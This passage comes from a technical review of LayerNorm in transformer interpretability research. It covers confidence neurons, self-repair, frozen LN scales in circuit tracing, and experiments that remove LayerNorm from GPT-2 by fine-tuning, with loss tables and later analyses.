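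To find the confidence neurons, Stolfo and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix and looked for neurons with large weights that affect all the logits almost equally. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They then used a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to rank directions in the residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits. Of the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small, about the last dozen barely affect the logits, and the confidence neurons write almost entirely to those.

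Their output is therefore like (0, 3, 0, −3) in the example. It makes the stream longer without contributing to any logit, so the final LayerNorm shrinks the differences between the logits, which makes the prediction less confident. The most likely token usually stays the same.

To test this, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the scale recalculated and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six confidence neurons, freezing the scale made the change much smaller, in some cases only a small fraction of the full effect. The random neurons serve as a control, showing that replacing a neuron's activation doesn't normally affect the loss through the scale.

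Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in six other models, including Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, which does not centre its input, but this makes no difference because the mechanism depends only on the division.

One of the strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Small works as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting loss.

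The same neuron is active during induction. Stolfo and colleagues made 100 sequences of 200 tokens, each consisting of 100 tokens of web text repeated once. GPT-2 Small was much more confident in the second half, as expected. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its first-half average, the entropy in the second half fell by up to a further 70%. When they forced three induction heads to attend only to the first token, as such heads usually do when inactive, the neuron's activation dropped almost to its first-half level.

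Induction heads therefore have two effects here: they raise the logit of the token they copy, and they activate a neuron that lowers the model's confidence in its prediction. An analysis with a frozen scale would find the first effect and miss most of the second. Baroni and colleagues report that the confidence neurons are inactive in their LN-free versions of GPT-2, which fits this account.

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that affect confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is in the training text. Because these neurons act on the logits directly, their effects remain when the LayerNorm scale is frozen.

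### LayerNorm and self-repair

Ablation experiments have the opposite problem, because the scale can change only as a result of the experiment. When researchers remove a head, the correct token's logit often falls by less than the head's contribution. If the head contributed 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is called self-repair. Earlier work had found self-repair on narrow tasks such as indirect object identification, where "backup" heads take over from the removed ones. Rushing and Nanda studied it on ordinary text and expected later attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of it.

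In one experiment on Pythia-1B, researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on an unrelated text and measured the effect over a million tokens. Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. The attention and MLP parts of a Pythia layer run in parallel, so the output of a last-layer head passes only through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding. Of these, only LayerNorm could compensate for the change to the head's output.

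When removing a head shortens the residual stream, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which amplifies the other components' outputs. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the output of a head that strongly predicts the right token often points partly in the same direction as the outputs of other components. Removing that head therefore shortens the stream, and replacing its output with an unrelated one is unlikely to restore the length.

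They checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most:

| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which the LN scale fell |
|---|---|
| Output on an unrelated text | 90.66% |
| Its average output | 98.75% |
| Zeros | 100% |

With zeros, removing a helpful head could even increase the correct logit, though this didn't happen for every head.

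Rushing and Nanda put LayerNorm's share at around 30%, but are inconsistent about what it is a share of. In their detailed analysis, it is a share of the head's own contribution, with each token's value clipped to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere, they describe it as a share of all self-repair. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

This kind of repair is also weaker than the name suggests. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, its closest competitor has 14.8, and removing a head lowers only the correct token's logit, by 0.5. With the LayerNorm scale frozen, the logits are 14.5 and 14.8. If LayerNorm then increases both by 2%, they become about 14.8 and 15.1. The correct token has regained more than half of what it lost but still ranks second.

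Rushing and Nanda think LayerNorm's part in self-repair is probably a side effect of the ablation. They recommend either freezing LayerNorm during ablations or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream most. Freezing is therefore a sensible correction here, though it would hide a real mechanism in the confidence neurons.

We can't determine which case we are in just by comparing a frozen run with an ordinary one, because the results differ in both cases. We also need to know whether the component changes the scale without intervention. There is good evidence that confidence neurons do, since their activations change without intervention when a text starts to repeat.

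### How the scale helps attention

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, argue that LayerNorm also makes it possible for heads to attend to some tokens at all. Suppose a head can attend to four positions with these stream vectors:

A = (4, 0), B = (0, 4), C = (−4, −4), D = (1, 1)

D lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, so it is a weighted average of them. Without LayerNorm, a position's score is a linear function of its vector. D's score is therefore the same weighted average of the scores of A, B and C. That average can't be higher than the highest of the three, so the head can't attend most to D, whatever the query is.

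Giving all the vectors the same length solves the problem. They then lie on a circle, and none of them is inside the shape formed by the others. A query that points in the direction (1, 1) now gives D the highest score. (This example leaves out the centring.)

Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer language model on Wikipedia with and without the division by the LN scale to see whether such "unselectable" positions occur in practice. Without the division, 51% of the vectors were unselectable in the first layer and 32% to 37% in the other layers. The model with the division had no unselectable vectors and a lower loss.

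They also found that a small model needed three times as many training steps without centring to learn to find the most frequent token in a sequence. Centring makes all the vectors orthogonal to (1, 1, …, 1), so a query in that direction gives every position a score of zero, and the head takes a plain average. But centring is linear and can be folded into the weights, so freezing LayerNorm introduces no error in this step.

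The models in both experiments had a residual stream of only eight dimensions. Brody and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are less evident in larger models. With hundreds of dimensions, a vector is much less likely to lie inside the convex hull of the others.

Freezing doesn't create unselectable positions on the text under study, because each position keeps its own scale and so its normalized vector is the same as in the real model. The argument matters more for a QK table that leaves out the scale, from which a reader may wrongly conclude that a head can't attend to a token. It also applies to models that use one fixed scale for every position, such as LN-free models.

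### Why researchers still freeze it

According to Baroni and colleagues, treating the scale as constant is the most common way to handle LayerNorm in interpretability research. It needs only one normal run of the model and no further training, and researchers still study the original model. On the text used in that run, the path weights are exact, and the paths' contributions add up to the real logits.

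Freezing the scale also keeps circuits manageable, because otherwise a complete diagram would have to connect each component to almost every later one through the scale. Most of these connections are probably weak. A component a tenth as long as the rest of the stream changes the scale by about 0.5% if it is at right angles to the rest, and by 10% if it points in the same direction.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced a model's MLP layers with a trained approximation made of more interpretable units, called features. For a particular prompt, they froze the attention patterns and LN scales at their values in the original model and added back the approximation's errors. The resulting model has exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt. Because the patterns and scales are frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from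 earlier features, so the researchers can draw a graph in which every connection has a definite strength.

The graph is less reliable for predicting what happens when something changes. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to both models and compared the results. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over more layers the differences grew, and the size of the effects became much less accurate than their direction. They suspect that the fixed scales cause these errors. This is plausible because a real LayerNorm divides by a larger number when a change makes the stream longer, which limits the change, whereas a frozen one keeps dividing by the same number.

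A frozen graph may also leave out how models discard old information. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that this growth makes room for new information. Instead of erasing what an earlier layer wrote, a later layer can write something larger, and LayerNorm then shrinks the earlier output. If the norm doubles, an earlier component's output is half as large after LayerNorm, unless a later layer amplifies it. With the LayerNorm scales fixed, the graph includes the smaller contribution but no connection from the later layers that made it smaller.

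A later extension of the method handles normalization in much the same way. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains where a head attends by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. If the model normalizes the stream before the query and key matrices, the method first passes each feature through a linear version of that step and puts the step's bias in a separate term. This can identify which features produced a high score, but not which ones changed it by altering the scale.

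Two of the 2026 studies described earlier avoid frozen scales. Turner, Wu and Batson chose a model without normalization, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues kept LayerNorm in their calculation.

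## Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 by fine-tuning

A frozen LN scale is correct only for the text it came from, so every new text needs new scales. If a single constant could replace a LayerNorm's scale at every position in every text, that LayerNorm would be linear, and researchers could merge it into the weights permanently. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made this replacement throughout GPT-2 Small and briefly fine-tuned the model so that it could adjust. Baroni and colleagues then did the same for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters.

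### Why the scales can't all go at once

Heimersheim started from an earlier observation that the LN scale doesn't vary much from one token to another. However, it tends to be much larger at the first position in a text and at the end-of-text token, which marks the boundary between documents. For other tokens, the average scale should be a fair approximation.

But when Heimersheim applied this approximation to all the scales in GPT-2 at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20 nats, and further training didn't repair the model. Guessing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8 nats.

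In a post about their project, Baroni and colleagues blame the failures in their own runs on a mismatch between the fixed number and the actual scale. An ordinary LayerNorm would correct a stream that is too long, but a fixed number doesn't, and the next layer can add to the error. If every block made the stream a further 20% too long, it would be about 9 times too long after the 12 blocks of GPT-2 Small and more than 6,000 times too long after the 48 blocks of GPT-2 XL. Real errors don't grow this regularly, but the example shows why removal might be harder in deeper models.

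### Heimersheim's procedure

GPT-2 has a LayerNorm before each attention layer, one before each MLP layer and one before the unembedding. Heimersheim treated the LayerNorm before attention as two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because the values were more sensitive to a fixed scale. He then replaced the scales in this order:

1. Fine-tune the model with every LayerNorm intact, for about 200 steps in the best run. Each step uses about 490,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.
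2. Replace the scales before the MLP layers, usually one block at a time, with some training after each replacement.
3. Do the same for the queries and keys, and then for the values.
4. Replace the scale before the unembedding.
5. Remove the special cases. Until this point, the first position has its own, larger number in every LayerNorm. The end-of-text token uses that number too, but only in the LayerNorms for the values.

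The fixed numbers came from 16 OpenWebText prompts. Most runs took around 1,000 steps (500 million tokens), or about two hours on a single A100 GPU.

Heimersheim reports five schedules. In one, he replaced the scales in all 12 blocks at the same step, and the loss on held-out OpenWebText never fell below 3.1 nats. This run kept the special cases and the final LayerNorm until later, which may be why it recovered at all. In another, he made each replacement at a separate step, which avoided the large jumps in loss but didn't produce the best model.

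These are the results for two of the LN-free models, each with a control that Heimersheim fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its LayerNorms intact:

| GPT-2 Small | OpenWebText loss | The Pile loss | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Control, 1,000 steps | 2.989 | 2.880 | 29.82% |
| LN-free, 1,000 steps | 3.014 | 2.926 | 29.54% |
| Control, 1,200 steps, varying learning rate | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
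| LN-free, 1,200 steps, varying learning rate | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |

The Pile is a more varied collection that includes program code and legal documents. HellaSwag asks a model to pick the right ending for a passage from four choices, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 Small does so little better than chance that HellaSwag can't show much about the effect of LayerNorm. (Heimersheim's text gives 30.0% as the original model's score, but in his results that figure belongs to the fine-tuned control.)

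The 1,000-step model's loss was 0.025 nats higher than its control's on OpenWebText and 0.046 higher on The Pile. The increases were 0.034 and 0.050 for the 1,200-step model, which Heimersheim considers his best. He estimates that an increase of 0.05 nats is roughly equivalent to training a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million, the size he gives for GPT-2 Small. He considers this a significant drop in performance by modern standards and doesn't expect companies to remove LayerNorm from their products. His aim was to give researchers a capable language model that is easier to understand completely.

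### Scaling the method up to GPT-2 XL

Baroni and colleagues call the replacement FakeLN:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

Replacing σ in the LayerNorm formula with a constant, σ̄, lets all of LayerNorm be folded into the next weight matrix.

They replaced the scales in the same order as Heimersheim: MLP inputs, queries and keys, values, and finally the unembedding. Each group runs from the first block to the last. This makes three replacements per block and one at the end:

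| Model | Blocks | Replacements | Steps at which they take place | Total steps | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 37 | 20 to 104 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 24 | 73 | 20 to 188 | 500 | 3.5 |
| Large | 36 | 109 | 30 to 534 | 600 | 8 |
| XL | 48 | 145 | 50 to 722 | 800 | 26 |

A step again uses about half a million tokens, so GPT-2 XL needed roughly 410 million tokens and GPT-2 Small 160 million. XL has about 12 times as many parameters, so the data requirement grew much more slowly than the model. Baroni and colleagues took this as a sign that removal is feasible in larger models. In their post, they caution that they have too little data for a reliable scaling law and that compute seems to grow exponentially. But their figures suggest slower growth. GPU hours increased by a factor of 17 between Small and XL, only a little faster than the number of parameters, although the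 two largest models ran on different hardware.

Heimersheim's method worked without changes on GPT-2 Small and Medium, but failed on Large and XL because the gradients exploded. Gradients determine how far each training step moves the weights, so a very large gradient can ruin a model in a single step. Baroni and colleagues made two main changes to prevent this.

They stopped measuring the average scale, σ̄, in advance, because it drifts during training and an old measurement could be well off by the time a LayerNorm was replaced. Instead, they updated the average with every batch and fixed it only when they replaced the LayerNorm. For GPT-2 Large and XL, they used a moving average over many batches, because some small batches gave unrepresentative values.

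They also added a second term to the training loss:

L_aux = λ · average of (σ − σ̂)² over all positions

Here σ is the LN scale at one position, just before the unembedding, and σ̂ is the average scale over the batch, excluding the first position and the end-of-text tokens. The penalty still covers those positions, so training pushes their outlying scales towards the average. The weight λ was between 0.01 and 0.1. This auxiliary loss fell quickly at the start, which means the model learned to make the sizes of its vectors more uniform before most of the replacements. A fixed number then approximates the scale better, so each replacement disrupts the model less.

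The penalty also helped with the first position. Baroni and colleagues found that a bug in the original method applied the special number to that position incorrectly. Fixing it made LayerNorm removal smoother, but taking away the special number at the end almost always ruined the model. Their published version of FakeLN has no special cases. The bug doesn't cast doubt on Heimersheim's final scores, because his finished models have no special cases either.

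### Losses against the original and against the control

Baroni and colleagues compared each LN-free model with the original GPT-2 and with a control. The control was fine-tuned for the same number of steps with the same learning-rate schedule, but kept its LayerNorms and had no auxiliary loss. They tested the models on the two datasets Heimersheim used and on a filtered version of The Pile that excluded sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. These tokens are mostly formatting characters, such as tabs and non-breaking spaces.

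| Text and model | Original | Control | LN-free | LN-free minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText, Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 |
| OpenWebText, Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 |
| OpenWebText, Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 |
| OpenWebText, XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 |
| The Pile, Small | 2.845 | 2.851 | 2.885 | +0.034 |
| The Pile, Medium | 2.516 | 2.575 | 2.658 | +0.083 |
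| The Pile, Large | 2.532 | 2.623 | 2.750 | +0.127 |
| The Pile, XL | 2.444 | 2.467 | 130.220 | +127.752 |
| Filtered Pile, Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | +0.065 |
| Filtered Pile, Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | +0.063 |
| Filtered Pile, Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | +0.009 |
| Filtered Pile, XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | +0.017 |

The controls, which were fine-tuned but kept LayerNorm, separate the effect of removing LayerNorm from the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on OpenWebText left every LN-free model with a lower loss on that dataset than the original GPT-2, but the controls improved even more. On the other datasets, fine-tuning made the controls worse. On the filtered Pile, loss rose by 0.081 nats for the LN-free GPT-2 Large and by 0.073 for its control, so removing LayerNorm accounts for only about a tenth of the increase.

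Baroni and colleagues report each loss difference relative to the better baseline, which isn't always the control. The table in their post lists only the control's losses but keeps differences measured from the original model. For GPT-2 Small, it lists a loss of 2.8112 for the control and 2.8757 for the model without LayerNorm, but gives the difference as 0.0858 instead of 0.0645. GPT-2 XL has the same gap to the control on OpenWebText as to the original on the filtered Pile, and the headline figure of about 0.03 nats matches both.

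The control doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of removing LayerNorm, because it was trained without the auxiliary loss. Part of each gap could therefore come from forcing all the vectors to a similar size. Anyone using an LN-free model in place of the original GPT-2 also needs the comparison with the original, since fine-tuning can change a model's mechanisms whether or not it removes LayerNorm.

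On GPT-2 Small, the newer procedure takes 300 steps compared with Heimersheim's 1,000, but it leaves a larger gap on OpenWebText, 0.067 nats compared with 0.025. The gaps on The Pile are closer, at 0.034 and 0.046 nats respectively.

### A gap that more training didn't close

The gap between the LN-free models and the controls stayed about the same with longer fine-tuning, although Baroni and colleagues had expected it to close. Heimersheim's runs fit this pattern. On OpenWebText, an LN-free model he trained for 2,450 steps still had a loss 0.032 nats higher than that of a control trained for 2,000 steps.

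They suggest that LayerNorm gives a small benefit that further training can't replace. In their post, they also mention two other possible causes, the loss of the confidence neurons and the removal procedure itself. Losing the confidence neurons isn't really a rival explanation, since those neurons work through the LN scale. If the removal procedure were the cause, though, a better one might avoid the performance loss.

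### Larger gaps on The Pile

For Medium and Large, removing LayerNorm did far more harm on The Pile than on OpenWebText. One explanation is that the models couldn't adjust to characters missing from the fine-tuning data. The filtered results support this for Large, where the gap to the control drops from 0.127 to 0.009 nats. They don't support it for Medium, which keeps most of its gap, or for Small, whose gap grows from 0.034 to 0.065 nats. Heimersheim had also seen more damage on The Pile and wondered whether LN-free models generalize worse, but he wasn't sure what to conclude.

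The mean loss of 130 nats for GPT-2 XL comes from three of the 10,000 test sequences. The median loss over all tokens is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Raising the mean this much over roughly ten million tokens requires an average loss of more than 400,000 nats per token in those three sequences.

One of the three sequences is program code, where the loss was 51 nats at the first tab and reached about 600,000 some lines later at a pair of brackets. The other two are a court opinion, where the very bad predictions began at a page-break character, and an article about a book, where they began at a line break. In all three, the first such prediction came just after a line break, at a character or combination that doesn't occur in OpenWebText.

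An ordinary final LayerNorm would probably have prevented losses of this size. It gives every vector the same length before applying the gain, so the weights set an upper limit on the logits. With a fixed scale, a stream vector that is a thousand times too long produces logits about a thousand times too large, and the model assigns a wrong token a probability extremely close to 1. Such inputs are rare, and a researcher studying ordinary English text with GPT-2 XL may never encounter one. The problem would not show up in a median or on a filtered test set, and it shows up in the mean only if the test set includes such a sequence.

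### Failures during removal

The procedure is also less reliable than the finished models suggest. Some training runs reached a loss from which they never recovered, and Baroni and colleagues often had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Some failures developed over several steps as the gradients grew, while others happened in a single step. Spacing out the replacements helped only with the slower failures. GPT-2 Large and XL also needed a lot of compute-intensive tuning.

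Most of the explosions happened while they were replacing the scales for the values, even though the largest jumps in the loss came earlier, at the MLP inputs. In some experiments, they could replace the MLP scales in all blocks at once, and do the same for the query and key scales, but they always had to leave gaps between blocks for the values. This agrees with Heimersheim's experience. It is probably because an error in the scale of a value vector directly changes the head's output, while an error in a query or key affects only the attention weights, which still add up to one.

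### What the results say about LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues have reworded their conclusion since their July 2025 preprint, where they wrote in the abstract that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the abstract of a September 2025 workshop version, they wrote instead that it is not essential at inference for comparable performance in language modelling. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and its abstract limits the claim to "these models". The headline loss for GPT-2 XL is still 0.03 nats, so the new wording doesn't reflect a worse result.

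The later versions describe the evidence much better. A model that learns to work without LayerNorm shows that good predictions don't require it at inference, but the original model may still use it. In the original GPT-2 Small, for example, confidence neurons affect the loss mainly through the final LayerNorm scale. The preprint's claim was also hard to reconcile with its own report of a lasting benefit from LayerNorm. These results don't cover the early stages of training, when all of these models had LayerNorm.

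Heimersheim also argues that LN-free models perform so well that treating LayerNorm as linear, with frozen scales, probably doesn't hide important behaviour. This is only weak support for freezing, because his models had about 1,000 steps of fine-tuning to adapt. He acknowledges in a footnote that GPT-2 doesn't work at all with fixed average scales without this extra training.

### Fading out every scale together

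Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed all the scales over the same period, but gradually. Each LayerNorm in their method computes a mixture:

g · γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ ⊙ (x − μ) + β

Every layer uses the same g. When g is 1, this is an ordinary LayerNorm, and when g is 0, the scale is gone. Training starts with g at 1 and lowers it smoothly to 0. The constant c makes the two parts agree as closely as possible when g begins to fall. γ̃ starts as a copy of the gain γ and is then trained separately.

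They fine-tuned GPT-2 with most of the same settings as Baroni and colleagues, whose one-at-a-time models they also evaluated:

| Model | OpenWebText, one at a time | OpenWebText, gradual | The Pile, one at a time | The Pile, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.080 | 3.069 | 2.885 | 2.833 |
| Medium | 2.764 | 2.772 | 2.658 | 2.625 |
| Large | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.750 | 2.654 |
| XL | 2.505 | 2.531 | 130.220 | 2.650 |

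Removing every scale over the same period is therefore possible, and the earlier failures came from doing it abruptly. The gradual method did better on The Pile at every size, and its GPT-2 XL avoided the catastrophic mean loss that the one-at-a-time version had on one test set. On OpenWebText, the gradual version of Large matched its control's loss of 2.624, which suggests that the removal procedure caused at least part of the "persistent" gap. But XL was 0.051 nats behind its control, twice the gap from the one-at-a-time method. Kanavalau and colleagues give one figure per model, with no spread over repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

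Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the final LayerNorm is hard to remove. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the correct one's logit is higher by 2, which gives a loss of 0.127 nats. If the model doubles the length of the final vector, the gap grows to 4 and the loss drops to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. A final LayerNorm prevents this because it cancels any change in length. They proved that without one, each small training step lengthens the vector whenever the correct token has the higher logit. In small models that they trained from scratch, the logits grew rapidly once the final normalization was gone.

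To stop this, they penalized vectors whose length differed from a fixed value measured before the removal. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues instead uses the current batch average as its target, which keeps the vectors similar in length but doesn't stop them all from growing together.

### Models other than GPT-2

Most newer language models use RMSNorm, where the same replacement is possible in principle. Kanavalau and colleagues tested it on models with 1 to 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They started training with normalization and removed all of it during the same run. The models' average final losses were 0.8% to 1.8% higher than those of ordinary models. The average for the 9-million-parameter models excludes one of six runs, which had an unusually high loss.

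Kanavalau and colleagues tested removal during training on very small models, not on an already trained RMSNorm model such as Llama. They also caution that they didn't test the extreme activations that occur in large modern models. GPT-2 XL's three bad sequences show how much damage such activations can do once the scale is fixed.

Baroni and colleagues adapted their code to Pythia, a family of models that uses LayerNorm, but wrote in their 2025 post that they ran out of time to finish. In their ICLR slides, they ask whether removal generalizes "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)", which leaves it unclear whether they eventually succeeded with Pythia. They also list the causes of instability during removal as an open question.

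## What changes inside GPT-2 once LayerNorm is gone

With fixed scales, every normalization step in GPT-2 is linear, so methods that already treat LayerNorm as linear should become more accurate. Baroni and colleagues tried two such methods on their LN-free models and found that one became exact but the other didn't improve. They also found that the models had changed in ways that matter to anyone using them in place of the original GPT-2.

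Most of their experiments compare the LN-free model with both the original and the fine-tuned control.

### Direct effects become exact

Baroni and colleagues measured the error of direct logit attribution (DLA), which keeps the final LN scale frozen, for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 examples from the filtered Pile. They averaged the absolute difference between DLA and the true direct effect, then divided by the average size of the direct effect:

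| GPT-2 Small | Average DLA error |
|---|---|
| Original | 49% |
| Control | 58% |
| LN-free | 0% |

The interval they give for the control runs from 39% to 75%, so it isn't clear that fine-tuning made DLA any worse.

The zero follows from the algebra. Let r be the final stream, c the component's output, C the centring matrix and σ̄ the fixed scale. The direct effect is then

W_U·(γ ⊙ C·r/σ̄ + β) − W_U·(γ ⊙ C·(r − c)/σ̄ + β) = W_U·(γ ⊙ C·c)/σ̄

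The bias and the rest of the stream cancel, leaving the DLA formula. In the original model, LayerNorm scales r and r − c differently, so the rest of the stream doesn't cancel. A correct LN-free model couldn't have given any other result, so the experiment was a check on the software.

The property is still useful. In the earlier example of a stream made of two equal components, each had a DLA of 1.41 but a direct effect of 0. If the scale is fixed at 2.83, removing one component lowers the logit by 1.41 and removing both lowers it by 2.83. Researchers can then use the same number for a component's share of the logit and for the effect of removing it.

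A fixed final scale also rules out the kind of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda traced to the final LayerNorm. But later heads and MLP layers can still compensate for a missing head, and DLA doesn't measure that. If later layers use what a head in an early block writes, most of that head's influence may pass through attention softmaxes and GeLU neurons, which are still nonlinear.

### Attribution patching doesn't improve

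Baroni and colleagues used a version of activation patching that inserts activations from a "clean" prompt into a run on a "corrupted" one. Each activation needs its own run, so testing the residual stream before each of GPT-2 Small's 12 blocks at 15 positions would take 180 patched runs for one pair of prompts.

Attribution patching estimates all these results from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training:

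estimated change = gradient · (clean activation − corrupted activation)

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the corrupted activation moves slightly. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant up to the clean activation, which is guaranteed only if everything after the patch is linear.

LayerNorm can violate this assumption badly. Suppose the corrupted stream is (4, 0, −4, 0), the clean one is (−4, 0, 4, 0), and the logit is the dot product of the normalized stream with (1, 0, −1, 0). The patch changes the logit from 2.83 to −2.83. But a small step from the corrupted stream towards the clean one only shortens the vector, and LayerNorm cancels any change in length. The gradient in this direction is therefore 0, and attribution patching predicts no change. With a fixed scale of 2.83, it would correctly predict a change of −5.66.

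Neel Nanda had singled out LayerNorm as a difficult nonlinearity for this reason, and Baroni and colleagues expected the LN-free model to give better estimates. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with 480 indirect object identification prompts that varied in their names, places and objects. They paired each prompt with versions that had the names in other orders, and kept all prompts the same length, with the names at the same positions. They patched the whole residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to do especially badly, and measured the effect on a normalized logit difference.

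For each block, they added up the absolute errors at all positions and subtracted the LN-free model's total from the control's, so a positive number would mean that removing LayerNorm had helped. The average over the blocks was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The LN-free model was slightly worse on average, but the difference is small compared with the variation between blocks.

Baroni and colleagues concluded that the errors probably come from the nonlinearities in the attention and MLP layers. This is plausible, since a patch before the first block passes through 12 layers of each. But the experiment measures only the total error, so removing LayerNorm could also have reduced one source of error and increased another. Without LayerNorm to limit its effect, a patch that increases the norm of the residual stream may push later softmaxes and neurons further from the point where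 the gradient was computed, which would increase their errors.

The result also covers only one task and only patches to the whole residual stream. Patches late in the network go through fewer nonlinear steps afterward, so they might benefit more from removing LayerNorm. In an LN-free model, attribution patching must be exact for the output of the last MLP layer if the measure is a plain logit difference, for the same reason that DLA is exact.

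### The first position loses its oversized vector

Baroni and colleagues also measured the unusually long residual stream vector at the first position of a text, using GPT-2 Medium and 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. In the original and the control, attention in layer 3 lengthens this vector from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the length of the vectors at other positions, and the vector shrinks again in the last few layers. The same jump happens in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small and between layers 7 and 13 of GPT-2 XL.

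In the LN-free version of GPT-2 Medium, the norm of the first vector stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. The control was also fine-tuned but kept the oversized vector, so fine-tuning does not explain the difference.

A likely reason is that ordinary LayerNorm removes differences in vector length before the next layer reads the vectors. It divides a first vector of length 3,600 by that vector's own large scale, so the vector reaches the next layer at a normal size. With one fixed scale for all positions, it would arrive several times too large, which creates strong pressure to shrink it during fine-tuning.

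However, the auxiliary loss, which the control lacked, also pushes the first position's scale towards the average, so this penalty may have shortened the vector, with the fixed scales contributing little. Baroni and colleagues report the same change in experiments without the auxiliary loss, but give no figures for them. Another reason to doubt that the penalty was the main cause is that it applies just before the unembedding, whereas the vector is longest in the middle of the network and has mostly shrunk again by the end. The LN-free models that Heimersheim trained in 2024 had no auxiliary loss, so measuring the first vector in those would be an easy independent check.

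### Most attention sinks survive

The oversized vector matters because of attention sinks. Many heads, including induction heads, give much of their attention to the first token when they are inactive. Earlier research identified the length of the first vector as a key part of this behaviour. It also suggested that sinks help prevent rank collapse by limiting how much information the heads mix between positions.

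Baroni and colleagues counted the heads in GPT-2 Medium that give the first token at least 30% of their attention. Of the model's 384 heads, 55.3% did so in the original (95% interval 53.1% to 58.1%) and 45.3% in the LN-free model (42.0% to 48.5%). The intervals don't overlap, but the comparison is with the original rather than the control, so fine-tuning may have caused part of the drop.

The drop is small given that the vector became at least seven times shorter. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the model has other ways to favour the first position, but they don't identify any. Even in the original model, the heads receive only the vector's direction, not its length. A long vector helps produce a sink if it always points the same way, because its key then looks the same in every text. Any other consistent sign of the first position could do the same, and an obvious candidate is the position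 vector that GPT-2 adds to each embedding.

### Confidence neurons stay in place but stop working

The confidence neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied work through the final LayerNorm scale, so they should have no effect if that scale is fixed.

To find these neurons, Baroni and colleagues divided the length of each last-layer neuron's output weights by the variance of its normalized effects on the logits, and picked the neurons with the highest ratios. In GPT-2 Medium, the top three were the same in the original, control and LN-free models. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. This raised the loss for all three neurons in the original model, but for none in the LN-free model.

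Replacing all three at once in the original model lowered the entropy of its predictions by more than 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. In the LN-free model, neither the entropy nor the loss changed.

Unlike the zero error of DLA, this result was not guaranteed. Fine-tuning could have repurposed the neurons, and one reader of Heimersheim's post on the first LN-free model had expected them to disappear with enough training. Instead, they kept their large weights and still wrote mostly to directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. This is probably because a neuron that doesn't affect the loss gets almost no gradient.

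The control's confidence neurons still worked, but their effect was clearly weaker than in the original model, so fine-tuning accounts for part of the difference between the original and the LN-free model. Baroni and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning settings weakened the effect, but say they have no good explanation. In GPT-2 Small and Medium, fine-tuning with or without LayerNorm also slightly reduced the set of directions that the unembedding ignores, which may have made the neurons less effective.

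These neurons also seem to matter less in larger models. Replacing the top three had about a tenth as much effect in the original GPT-2 XL as in Small, and in the opposite direction. Accounts of that direction conflict. According to the preprint, removing the neurons made XL more confident, but according to the post about the project, the neurons themselves make it more confident. The post is probably right, because XL is the exception in both accounts and removing the neurons made Medium more confident.

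### The LN-free models are overconfident

Baroni and colleagues noticed early on that their models without LayerNorm were overconfident. They measured this with the entropy of the output and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is right 65% of the time when it gives its top token a probability of 70%, the gap for those predictions is 0.05.

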